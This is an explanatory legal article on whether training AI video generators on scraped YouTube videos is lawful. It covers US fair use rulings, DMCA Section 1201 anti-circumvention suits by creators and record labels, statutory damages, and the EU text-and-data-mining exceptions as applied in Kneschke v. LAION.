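The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress and registers works, published a report on generative AI training in May 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* gives only its general conclusion, that some training may be fair use and some may not. The report considers non-commercial research likely to be fair use if the model can't reproduce parts of the works. It considers fair use unlikely where a company copies expressive works from pirate sources to generate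 competing content and could reasonably have bought a licence. Most uses, including the golf lesson on these facts, fall somewhere in between.

The report doesn't bind judges, and parts of the government disagree. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, the Justice Department has filed a brief arguing that training is fair use. Techdirt's *fair use* page covers the brief with approval. Ross cited the department's position in its own appeal but lost. Thomson Reuters had replied that the position did not help Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

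### What is the copying for?

A use is transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character from the original, and the more transformative it is, the stronger the fair use defence. Judge Alsup compared Anthropic's model to a reader who learns from books to write something different. On that view, the use of the golf lesson is clearly transformative, since the teacher made it to teach golf and the company used it to train a model on what moving pictures look like.

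The *Ross* court looked at the finished product instead. Ross never showed the headnotes to its customers, and the judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. But Ross used the headnotes to build a tool that helped people find law, which was also Westlaw's purpose in using them. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

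If other courts adopt this approach, much will depend on how broadly they describe the product. A general video generator makes footage of anything, so its purpose is fairly far from teaching golf. An app that the company sells for making sports tutorials is much closer. The teacher could also argue that both sides make videos for people to watch, and could cite *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023). There the Supreme Court held that the first fair use factor weighed against Andy Warhol's foundation because licensing his portrait of Prince to a magazine served essentially the same purpose as the photograph it was based on.

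Tools that find or label videos have a better fair use case than generators. In the Google Books case of 2015, an appeals court allowed the scanning of whole libraries for a search tool that gave readers information about books without replacing them. A model like the one Miech and colleagues trained on HowTo100M, which matches clips to text, resembles that tool. Generators also can't use the argument that protects many reaction videos, because they don't comment on the videos they are trained on. According to Law360's *Streamer's 'Lazy Reaction' Video May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, a California judge was inclined to dismiss a YouTube creator's suit over a streamer's response to a documentary because the streamer criticised and mocked the documentary in real time.

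### What kind of work is it, and how much did the company take?

The second fair use factor gives more protection to creative works than to factual ones. A golf lesson video combines unprotected advice with original filming and narration. The teacher has already published it, which helps the company a little. Judges rarely decide a case on this factor. Courts weighed it against both Anthropic and Meta, but both companies still won on training.

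The company copied the entire lesson, which would normally weigh against it. But Judges Alsup and Chhabria found that copying whole books was reasonable because a language model learns better from complete texts. A video company can make the same argument for copying complete clips, though it may have more trouble justifying its use of the sound if its model generates silent footage.

Ross copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but it lost on this factor too. The appeals court asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed. Ross could have written its own questions from about ten million judgments that anyone may use, but copying headnotes was quicker. The judges wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying". The teacher could argue that the company also had alternatives, such as using Creative Commons footage, buying video or filming a golfer. The company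 would answer that none of these offers the variety of YouTube. That is probably true of the collection as a whole, but it is hard to argue for any one golf lesson.

### Does the training harm the market?

*Bartz* and *Kadrey* disagree on the fourth fair-use factor, market harm, which is likely to decide the first video case. A model can harm a creator's market in several ways.

The simplest way a video generator could harm the market for a creator's video is by giving viewers the video itself. If people could type "golf lesson" and get a golf teacher's video back, or something very close to it, the company would be in serious legal trouble. Neither book case involved this kind of copying. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and in the *Kadrey* tests, Llama reproduced no more than fifty words of any plaintiff's book. A video generator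 might copy more or less than that, so the teacher would have to test it.

Judges have disagreed about whether new works that compete with the original without copying it count against fair use. Judge Alsup gave this competition no weight, saying that the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison because a single person can use a model to produce countless works in a fraction of the time. He called the resulting harm market dilution and thought it would often defeat a fair use defence, for example where generated romance or spy novels crowd out human ones. The Copyright Office had endorsed the idea a month earlier, while admitting that it was new territory.

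Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, disagrees in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), submitted to the court hearing the OpenAI cases. He argues that copyright is a set of individual rights and is poorly suited to addressing a speculative collective harm. A model trained on a million other sports videos would generate much the same golf clips without the golf lesson, so the teacher can't easily blame lost viewers on the copying of that lesson. The usual reply is that courts ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, and letting every company copy every golf video would affect the whole supply.

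Dilution seems a better argument for video than it was for books in *Kadrey*. Llama is a general text model that only sometimes produces books, whereas a video generator produces only video. Some creators would still have a much stronger case than others. Short generated clips are a good substitute for stock footage of golfers but a poor one for a fifteen-minute lesson from a teacher whom viewers know and trust, so the footage seller has more to lose than the teacher. Either would need evidence of harm, such as falling sales or customers who switched.

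Finally, the teacher can argue that the company should have paid for a licence, and that the lost fee is itself the harm. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument. An owner loses a possible fee whenever a court finds fair use, so counting that fee as harm would assume that the use wasn't fair. Other courts have still counted some lost fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court in New York counted those in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The trial judge in *Ross* counted a potential market for AI training data, even if Thomson Reuters had never sold such data. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, thought the judge had confused the first factor with the fourth.

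The *Ross* appeal ruling appears to be narrower than Mills reports. Brinsa says Thomson Reuters won the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The opinion's opening summary also relies on direct competition and a highly similar purpose. Mills reports that the appeal was decided on the licensing market, and that training is not fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging.

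Licences for video and music are becoming more common, which should help creators. YouTube has its setting for third-party training, and companies now pay for footage. Boisvert (2026) reports in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Suno, which makes a music generator, is training on licensed music after settling with Warner Music Group. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights holders' group, argues in its brief in the OpenAI cases that robust licensing markets for training already exist. Sag replies that licences which buy access or end a lawsuit do not establish a wider market. Suno's licence came out of a lawsuit. Sag also considers internet-scale licensing impossible. A record company with a large catalogue may be able to show a real market, but this will be harder for the golf teacher, whom nobody has offered a fee.

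### Does it matter how the company got the video?

Anthropic's purchased books were lawful copies and its pirated ones were not. A YouTube download fits neither category, because a teacher who posts a lesson there lets anyone watch it but does not offer a file to keep, and YouTube's terms forbid downloading one.

Judge Alsup objected that Anthropic had pirated books it could have bought, and kept them indefinitely whether or not it trained on them. A company that stores millions of downloaded videos for any future use is more open to the same objection than one that deletes them after training. Judge Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and excused both as fair use. Sag argues that copying from an unsavoury source is not a separate use and should be considered under the fourth fair use factor, where he accepts that lawful access may matter. The Copyright Alliance says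 that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use.

People at Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with a law firm's credentials after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and one employee had posed as a lawyer working alone. In *Ross*, the appeals court said in a footnote that this conduct counted against the company, so far as good faith still matters. A court would probably also count it against a company if its engineers knew YouTube's rules and hid their downloads behind household internet connections. But breaking a website's terms does not make a copy infringing, and getting past technical barriers is a separate violation under Section 1201.

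### Pending cases

Sag's brief, dated 29 October 2026, lists no fair use rulings on AI training apart from *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Ross*, so the first ruling on images, music or video was probably still to come. Lawyers disagree about how far *Ross* extends. Ross's tool only returned passages from existing judgments, and the court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, still sees a threat to generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the Westlaw headnotes should not have had copyright protection, because there are so few ways to state a point of law.

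The next rulings will probably concern text. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein has been asked to decide the OpenAI cases without a trial. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, calls these requests the most important opportunity yet to settle the question. In California, Judge Eumi Lee is considering whether Anthropic could train on the lyrics of 499 songs. She seemed open to the fair use defence on 21 October, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

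The case closest to video is the record companies' suit against Suno in Massachusetts. Suno admits taking its training audio from YouTube with yt-dlp, the program that the makers of LAION-BVD also used, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno uses music to generate music, much as video generators use video to generate video, and the judge may have to rule on market dilution. He will not rule soon, because the parties have until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could decide the case, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The first suit covers 560 recordings and a second covers more than 60,000. The labels can sue over that many recordings partly because they routinely register what they release.

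### Why many creators can't easily sue

The golf teacher must register before suing but can do so after discovering the copying, and can still sue if the Copyright Office refuses the application. However, registering that late usually rules out the most valuable remedy.

A court can award statutory damages without proof of loss. They run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Say a teacher publishes a video lesson on 1 March and a company downloads it for training on 1 May. If the teacher registers the copyright by the end of May, within three months of publication, statutory damages are available. If the teacher registers in September, the court can't award statutory damages or order the company to pay the teacher's legal fees. The teacher can claim only actual losses and whatever part of the company's profits came from the infringement. For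 one video among millions, both are likely to be tiny, and few lawyers would take the case.

Copying that happens after registration may not entitle the creator to statutory damages or attorney's fees. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), a federal appeals court in California held that a series of similar infringements begins with the first one. A company that copied a video before registration and trained on it again afterwards could argue that both acts were part of the same infringement.

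The *Bartz* settlement covered only books whose owners had registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication. The final list had about 480,000 titles, at roughly $3,000 each, out of more than seven million pirated copies. Some of the rest were duplicates, but authors who had not registered in time got nothing from the settlement.

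Book publishers routinely register their works, but the fees add up for people who post videos every week. Under the 2020 fee schedule, the cheapest application costs $45 and covers one work, so a weekly channel would pay $2,340 a year. Applicants can register up to ten unpublished works together for $85, but a creator who registered ten videos this way would have to finish them all before posting any. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal, can award up to $7,500 for a work registered late, but defendants may refuse to take part, and a large company would have good reason to.

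Creators outside the United States may be able to sue without registering, because that requirement covers only US works. It is unclear whether a video that appears worldwide at once on YouTube counts as a US work. In *Moberg v. 33T* (2009), a judge in Delaware held that a Swedish photographer's pictures did not become US works when a German website posted them, but other courts have been less sure. Foreign creators must still register in time to get statutory damages. Claims under Section 1201 don't require registration, which helps explain why YouTube creators have relied on them.

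## Does downloading a streamed video break US law on technical protection?

A creator who can't easily sue for copyright infringement may still be able to sue over the download. Section 1201, part of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids people to bypass certain technical protections on copyrighted works. If it covers downloads from YouTube, the golf teacher can sue without having registered the lesson, and the company might lose even if its training is fair use. Most of the judges known to have ruled on this claim have let it go forward, but no US court appears to have decided it after hearing evidence.

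### Access controls and copy controls

Section 1201(a)(1) forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the definitions in section 1201(a)(3), people circumvent a measure if they unscramble or decrypt the work without the copyright owner's authority, or if they bypass or disable the measure in some other way without that authority. A measure effectively controls access if it normally "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work.

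A measure can be weak and still "effectively" control access. Courts have treated the encryption on DVDs as an access control, even though it was weak and free software could remove it.

The law treats measures that hinder copying differently. A password on a streaming service controls access. If a subscriber has logged in and the service then stops them saving the film, that is a copy control. Section 1201 deals with the two as follows:

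| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past it | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Supplying tools made for getting past it | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Congress deliberately did not ban the act of bypassing copy controls, because copyright law already covers unlawful copying and someone with lawful access to a work may be entitled to copy part of it as fair use.

These cases therefore depend heavily on whether a court finds that YouTube's measures control access or only copying. Getting past an access control is unlawful in itself. If the measures only control copying, a company that gets past them to collect training data doesn't break Section 1201, and the golf teacher has only an infringement claim.

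### What YouTube's measures do

The fullest judicial account so far comes from the record companies' case against Suno, the music generator. Judge F. Dennis Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, summarises how the companies say YouTube works. Each video has a page address, which opens a page with a video player, and a file address, which viewers don't see and which leads to the picture and sound that the player plays. YouTube encrypts the file address with a rolling cipher, an algorithm that changes periodically, to prevent or hinder downloading.

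A viewer who clicks on the golf lesson notices none of this, because the player finds the file and starts the video without a password or payment. On this account, the cipher protects the file's address, whereas on a DVD the film itself is encrypted. Because the video was never scrambled, a creator may have to argue that a downloader "bypassed" the measure.

YouTube also checks for automated use and can slow or refuse requests that seem to come from a program. A person watching a few lessons will rarely run into these checks, but a company collecting millions of videos probably will. In one of the creators' cases, against TikTok's owner ByteDance, the amended complaint lists five separate measures, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *ted entertainment v meta*. The original complaint described them only in general terms. The longer list makes sense because the creators need only one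 of the five to be an access control.

### Does the free player leave the door open?

Creators rely on *Disney v. VidAngel*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 2017. VidAngel used software to decrypt film discs so that it could stream versions without the swearing, sex or violence. It argued that the encryption didn't control access, since it could have decrypted the same discs with an ordinary licensed player. The court disagreed because the studios had given the keys only to makers of licensed players, so buying a disc gave VidAngel permission to watch the film on one of those players but not to decrypt it by other means.

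Ted Entertainment, which runs the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions, argues in its brief against OpenAI (Ted Entertainment, 2026) that permission to stream a video is not permission to obtain the underlying file.

The companies prefer *Lexmark v. Static Control*, a 2004 decision by an appeals court in Ohio. Lexmark's printers ran an electronic check that rejected other makers' toner cartridges, and Lexmark argued that the check controlled access to the printer's software. Anyone who bought the printer could read that software from its memory without going through the check. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock, and concluded that it did not control access to the software.

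Amazon (2026), which Ted Entertainment has also sued, argues that the creators' claim fails because they concede that their videos are publicly accessible. Apple says the creators are suing under the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*.

The two sides also disagree about what a "work" is. The Copyright Act distinguishes a work from the copies that contain it, and Section 1201 refers to access to a work. A company can therefore argue that the work is the golf lesson and anyone who presses play has access to it. Ted Entertainment replies that the law protects access to a work as it exists in a digital copy.

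*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which binds trial judges in California, gives the creators some support. The case concerned a measure that blocked some players from the servers of the online game World of Warcraft. The appeals court held that the measure controlled access to the live game, but not to the game's code or its individual pictures and sounds, because buyers could reach those on their own computers. The same measure can therefore protect a work in one form and not in another. The comparison with YouTube is imperfect, however, because the live game offered something that the stored files did not, while the golf lesson is the same fifteen-minute video whether someone streams or downloads it.

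### Judge Saylor's order in the Suno case

The record companies first sued Suno only for copyright infringement. They asked to add a claim under Section 1201 after Suno told them, in May 2025, that it had downloaded recordings from YouTube. Suno objected that the claim was bound to fail, but on 18 August 2026 Judge Saylor let the companies add it, drawing three principles from earlier cases.

A measure can control access without keeping everybody out. The legal definition assumes that people have and use an authorised way in, so the fact that anyone can watch YouTube for free doesn't settle the question. Judge Saylor tested Suno's argument against the DVD cases. He reasoned that if Suno were right, the encryption on a disc would stop being an access control as soon as studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

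He also accepted the principle from *Lexmark* that a measure does not control access if people can readily reach the work without encountering it. But there was no indication that anyone could readily reach the recordings except through YouTube's player. If the player has to go through the cipher to find the file, as he thought it reasonable to infer, the *Lexmark* principle does not apply.

The remaining principle, which may help the companies most, is that using the authorised process without permission is not circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a company entered a website with someone else's password. A New York judge held that this was not circumvention, because the company had used the password system rather than bypassing it.

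Suno could argue that its download programs handle YouTube's pages much as a web browser does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a similar argument in 2020 for youtube-dl, the program from which yt-dlp descends. The software site GitHub had removed youtube-dl after a record industry complaint, and later restored it. Creators can cite *VidAngel*, where the court held that only authorised players had the decryption keys. YouTube has not authorised yt-dlp as a player.

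Judge Saylor did not choose between these views. He wrote that the programs might use an authorised route, bypass the cipher, or fall somewhere in between, and that evidence was needed to decide. He also left open how YouTube's own player reaches the file. These technical facts may matter more than the analogies, because if the player can show a video without using the cipher, Suno has a strong case under *Lexmark*.

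### How other judges have ruled

These are the known rulings on whether YouTube's measures could support a Section 1201 claim:

| Case | Court | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yout v. RIAA* | Connecticut | 2022 | Download site lost; appeal pending in April 2026 |
| *Cordova v. Huneault* | Northern California | Before August 2026 | Claim may proceed |
| *Sony v. Uncharted Labs* | New York | 15 April 2026 | Claim may proceed |
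| *UMG v. Suno* | Massachusetts | 18 August 2026 | Companies may add the claim |
| *Ted Entertainment v. Snap* | Central California | 19 August 2026 | Claim may proceed |
| *Ted Entertainment v. ByteDance* | Northern California | 2 October 2026 | Claim may proceed |
| *Ted Entertainment v. Apple* | Northern California | 9 October 2026 | Claim may proceed |
| Suit against Runway | New York | Reported November 2026 | Claim may proceed |

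The table makes the creators' position look stronger than it is. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they could add up to a violation. At that stage, the defendant hasn't had to produce evidence and the creators haven't had to prove anything. Agreement among several judges shows that the creators' theory is plausible, which will help them negotiate settlements, but it is much weaker evidence of who would win at trial.

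In *Yout*, the oldest case, the downloading service was the plaintiff. Yout runs a website that saves YouTube videos as files. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, used DMCA notices to have many of the site's links removed from Google's search results. Yout's operator, Johnathan Nader, sued in 2020 for a declaration that the site was lawful, and the court dismissed the case in 2022. According to Van der Sar (2025), *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, it concluded that Yout had failed to show that it doesn't circumvent YouTube's protection measures. The gaps in Yout's account counted against it because it had brought the suit, and a creator who sues a scraper has to fill those same gaps.

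Yout appealed in 2023, with support from the EFF and GitHub. It argues there is nothing to circumvent, because anyone with a browser can reach YouTube's videos. The RIAA replies that Yout confuses the right to watch a stream with the right to download a copy. The appeal appears to be the closest any of these cases has come to a binding answer. A decision would bind the New York trial courts hearing the cases against Udio and Runway. The California judges would not have to follow it, though they would probably read it closely.

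*Cordova v. Huneault* is a dispute between two YouTube creators over copied footage. The defendant said that nobody had used a ripping tool and that screen recording could explain the copy. Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi let the claim continue, deciding only that the plaintiff had alleged enough. Slashdot, a technology news site, reports this as a finding that the rolling cipher is an access control. The defence could matter later, because someone who records the screen while YouTube's own player runs seems not to have bypassed the cipher, although the recording is still a copy.

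In *Sony v. Uncharted Labs*, record companies say the music generator Udio used yt-dlp to take recordings from YouTube. In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein (2026) found that the complaint did not explain YouTube's technical protection measures well enough for him to classify them. He let the claim continue and told Udio it could make its argument again once there was evidence.

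The record companies have made their claim harder to argue, though, by saying in their complaints that the cipher exists to prevent or hinder downloading, copying and distribution, which sounds a lot like a copy control. In the Udio case, they argue that a measure can control both access and copying.

### Ted Entertainment's seven lawsuits

Ted Entertainment has sued alongside two golf businesses, Golfholics and Matt Fisher, who runs the channel MrShortGame Golf. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA anti-circumvention cases* lists suits against Apple, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI, each making essentially the same single claim. In January, Ted Entertainment (2026) filed a complaint against a seventh defendant, Snap, accusing it of getting past technical measures to scrape millions of videos from YouTube.

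The creators chose not to claim infringement, so they do not have to meet the registration requirement, and fair use is not at issue, at least for now. That choice also lets the companies argue that the creators are really complaining about copying.

The Snap case concerns the makers of Panda-70M, a list of video links that comes with a program for downloading the videos. Judge Andre Birotte has combined the suit with another by the YouTube creator Nicole Chmura, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *chmura v snap*. In June the creators told him that every trial court to consider YouTube's protection measures had declined to rule as a matter of law that they fall outside Section 1201(a), according to MLex's *YouTube creators oppose Snap motion to dismiss US copyright claims* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports that he ruled for the creators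 in August.

In the ByteDance case, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360. The models in the case include MagicVideo, which turns text and images into video (MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026)). A week later, Judge Richard Seeborg let the claim against Apple proceed. The New York ruling against Runway came in a separate proposed class action by YouTube users (Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

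MLex reported that at a hearing in July 2026, a judge in Silicon Valley pressed the creators suing Nvidia on whether their case was really about copyright infringement rather than access, and whether the court should dismiss it. It is unclear how the judge ruled.

Amazon has another defence that doesn't depend on the cipher. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon told a court in Seattle that the creators had not linked it to particular datasets, so their claim about its video generator Nova Reel was speculation. Section 1201(a)(1) applies to whoever gets past the measure, so a creator has to show that the defendant, or someone working for it, downloaded the videos. That is easier against Snap and ByteDance, whose researchers named HD-VILA-100M in their papers, than against a company that has published little about its training data.

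OpenAI's motion to dismiss is also pending, with a hearing expected in mid-December 2026.

### Robots.txt and checks for bots

Section 1201 probably does not cover robots.txt files, which site owners use to ask scrapers to stay away but which do not block them. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the publisher of PCMag and Mashable complained that OpenAI had collected its articles despite its robots.txt file. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that part of the case on 15 December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) calls this the first ruling of its kind in AI copyright litigation. YouTube's robots.txt is therefore unlikely to give the golf teacher a claim, even though YouTube's terms refer to it.

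A check that blocks bots has a better chance of counting as technical protection under Section 1201, as two lawsuits against SerpApi show. SerpApi sells automated access to Google's search results, and Google tries to keep programs out with SearchGuard, which uses tests such as CAPTCHAs to tell people from machines. Google sued SerpApi under Section 1201. A California judge dismissed the case in July 2026, but Google may refile it.

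The problem was that Section 1201 requires the copyright owner to have authorised the measure, and Google doesn't own most of what appears in its results. Google said in its complaint that it had licences but did not set out their terms, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

Reddit, the discussion site, did better on 31 July. It had sued SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company that allegedly used SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. Reddit described contract terms that restricted use of the posts and required Google to protect them. The court accepted that these terms could amount to authority for SearchGuard, even if nobody had approved it specifically. It also rejected the argument that a measure can't control access if people can read the same content freely, and compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for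 residents but not for other visitors.

If other courts agree, a creator might not need to rely on the rolling cipher. YouTube's bot checks would count as access controls because they keep programs out, even though everyone else can watch. It should also be easier to show that the copyright owner authorised the protection on YouTube than on a search engine, since the golf teacher uploaded the lesson to a service whose terms ban downloading. That might not help with a stranger's unauthorised copy of the lesson, because the teacher never authorised YouTube to protect that copy.

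The *Reddit* court also dismissed a claim that SerpApi had supplied a tool for defeating a copy control. SearchGuard restricts who gets in but doesn't limit what they do afterwards, and the judge thought that treating it as a copy control too would blur Congress's distinction between access and copying. Scrapers can use the same reasoning to argue that YouTube's cipher is a copy control, because YouTube lets everyone watch and restricts only what they do with the video.

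The ruling may also give platforms a way to sue. Reddit's users own their posts, but the court held that Section 1203, which lets "any person injured" sue, is not limited to copyright owners. YouTube could perhaps use this rule against scrapers, even if copyright law displaces its contract claims. Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition failed because copyright law displaced them, as similar claims have in other training cases.

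### Does Section 1201 override fair use?

Critics say Section 1201 lets companies block uses that copyright law permits. If the cipher is an access control, a researcher who downloads a hundred golf lessons to study how people teach, or a YouTuber who downloads a clip to criticise it, may break the law even if a court would have called the copying fair use. The platform also greatly influences what is protected, because it chooses which measures to install.

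Yout makes a version of this objection in its appeal, arguing that the 2022 decision destroyed the distinction between access controls and copy controls, and that this distinction leaves room for fair use. Mike Masnick, whose criticisms appear on Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page, objects more broadly to companies using the law to charge for access to the open web. He points out that Google built its own business by scraping other people's sites.

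Soon after the law passed, people who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs argued in *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000) that Congress could not have meant to stop people from reaching works for fair use. They lost in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York and again on appeal. The appeals court said that fair use has never guaranteed access to a work by the user's preferred method or in its original format. On that reasoning, the researcher can take notes, quote from the lesson or film the screen instead of downloading the video.

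Filming the screen instead of downloading is more practical for a critic who needs ten seconds of footage than for someone who needs a large collection. Nobody can do it for a million videos, so a ban on downloading would in practice stop people from building large video datasets without permission. Creators may see that as the purpose of the law.

Defenders can also point out that every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on getting past access controls. Since 2021 one exemption has allowed researchers at non-profit universities to decrypt films for text and data mining, but only for scholarly research and teaching. It covers discs and digital downloads that the university owns or has licensed without a time limit. It doesn't appear to cover YouTube streams, and a company training a commercial model would not qualify in any case.

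Whether fair use matters in these cases depends partly on where the creator sues. In *MDY*, the California appeals court held that getting past an access control can be unlawful even without any connection to infringement, though it did not decide whether fair use could be a defence. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door openers, another appeals court required a reasonable connection to infringement. Under that rule, a company whose training is fair use would have a good argument that it did not violate Section 1201 either. The *Reddit* court did not choose between the rules because it thought Reddit's claim met the stricter one. Most of Ted Entertainment's cases are in California, where the law is currently more favourable to creators.

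### What a creator could recover

A creator who wins under Section 1201 can ask for actual losses and the violator's profits, or choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention". Rulta's *How AI companies broke into YouTube and what it means for creators* lists $2,500 per violation, but that is the maximum.

Suppose the golf teacher has 1,000 videos on YouTube, and a company gets past an access control once to download each of them. The teacher would be entitled to between $200,000 and $2.5 million. The comparison with copyright infringement looks like this:

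| Claim over 1,000 videos | Minimum | Maximum | Timely registration needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 | $200,000 | $2.5 million | No |
| Copyright infringement | $750,000 | $30 million, or $150 million if wilful | Yes |

A teacher who registered every video in time has a more valuable infringement claim, but registering them one by one would have cost $45,000.

Statutory damages can become very large when many creators sue together. HD-VILA-100M draws on 3.3 million videos. If one company had unlawfully downloaded each of them once, damages would total between $660 million and $8.25 billion. Even a company that thinks it would probably win might prefer to settle.

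Actual awards could differ from these totals. The companies could argue that running a download program is one act, however many files it fetches. Creators would say that each file is a separate act, and that downloading a video again for a second dataset counts twice. Counting each download fits the harm better, but the judges in the YouTube cases have not yet had to decide the question. A court can also reduce or cancel the award if the violator proves that it didn't know, and had no reason to think, that it was breaking the law. A company whose engineers discussed YouTube's restrictions in their messages would struggle to prove this. A university may do better, because a court must cancel the damages if a non-profit educational institution proves the same thing.

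Some claims may also be too late. Creators have three years to sue, though many courts count from when the creator discovered the violation or should have discovered it. For downloads from 2021 or 2022, a creator would probably have to rely on that rule and argue that they couldn't reasonably have discovered the download sooner because the datasets don't list creators by name.

A court can also order a violator to stop, to pay the winner's legal fees, and to modify or destroy any "device or product involved in the violation". Creators could argue that a model trained on the downloaded videos is such a product. Such an order would threaten a company much more than damages of $200 a video. But the model did not help anyone get past YouTube's measures, and a judge may well decide that the phrase covers only the tools used to do so.

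## When is permission needed in Europe and elsewhere?

European copyright law has no open-ended defence like fair use, so a company in Berlin that copies the golf lesson needs the teacher's permission unless a specific exception covers the copying. The EU's 2019 copyright directive, which member states had to write into national law by June 2021, contains two exceptions that cover much of what dataset builders do. One is for research, and creators can't object to it. The other is open to everyone, unless the creator has objected in the right form before the copying happens.

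These rules apply to copying in the EU, wherever the creator lives. If a company copies a Berlin teacher's lesson in California, US law decides whether it needed permission. European law can do little about datasets built in the US or China, but it matters a great deal for LAION-BVD, which was built in Germany.

### Two exceptions for text and data mining

Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, quotes the directive's definition of text and data mining in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026): "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The definition covers pictures, sound and video as well as text.

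Article 3 lets research organisations, and institutions such as libraries and museums, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies, if stored securely, to check their results later. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. A contract can't override this exception, so YouTube's ban on downloading doesn't by itself prevent a university in Paris from copying videos for research.

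Article 4 lets anyone, including a company training a commercial model, copy lawfully accessible works for mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. This exception doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use in an appropriate manner, which for online works means in a machine-readable form. The directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, mention metadata and a website's terms as places for a reservation. If the golf teacher has already made a valid reservation, the Berlin company needs a licence to download the lesson and train a video generator on it. Without the reservation, it can copy the lesson for training without asking or paying.

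Both exceptions allow copying videos but not publishing the copies. Like other exceptions in EU copyright law, they may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Opponents of AI training argue that using works to train a model that competes with them breaks this rule.

### *Kneschke v. LAION*

The leading case concerns a photograph that Robert Kneschke, a German professional photographer, offered through a stock agency, which showed a watermarked preview on its website. In the second half of 2021, LAION was building LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, with descriptions. It downloaded images from an existing list of addresses and used software to check whether each description matched its image. LAION dropped the poor matches and published the links and descriptions for the rest, including Kneschke's preview.

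Kneschke asked the regional court in Hamburg to forbid LAION from copying the photograph for training datasets. The claim was about the download, since LAION-5B contains no images. The agency's terms had banned bots from downloading or scraping its content since at least January 2021.

The court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It rejected LAION's argument that the copy was only a passing technical one, because LAION had fetched the image deliberately to analyse it. But the judges held that LAION had made the copy for text and data mining, because comparing a picture with its description is a search for a correlation.

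Kneschke had argued that mining means extracting information hidden in data, not using creative content, and that lawmakers in 2019 weren't thinking of generative AI. The judges found the line between hidden information and creative content unclear. They also treated building a dataset as separate from training a model and from making new pictures, since nobody can foresee when a dataset is built what the later stages will produce. And the EU's AI Act requires model developers to respect reservations of rights under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training data.

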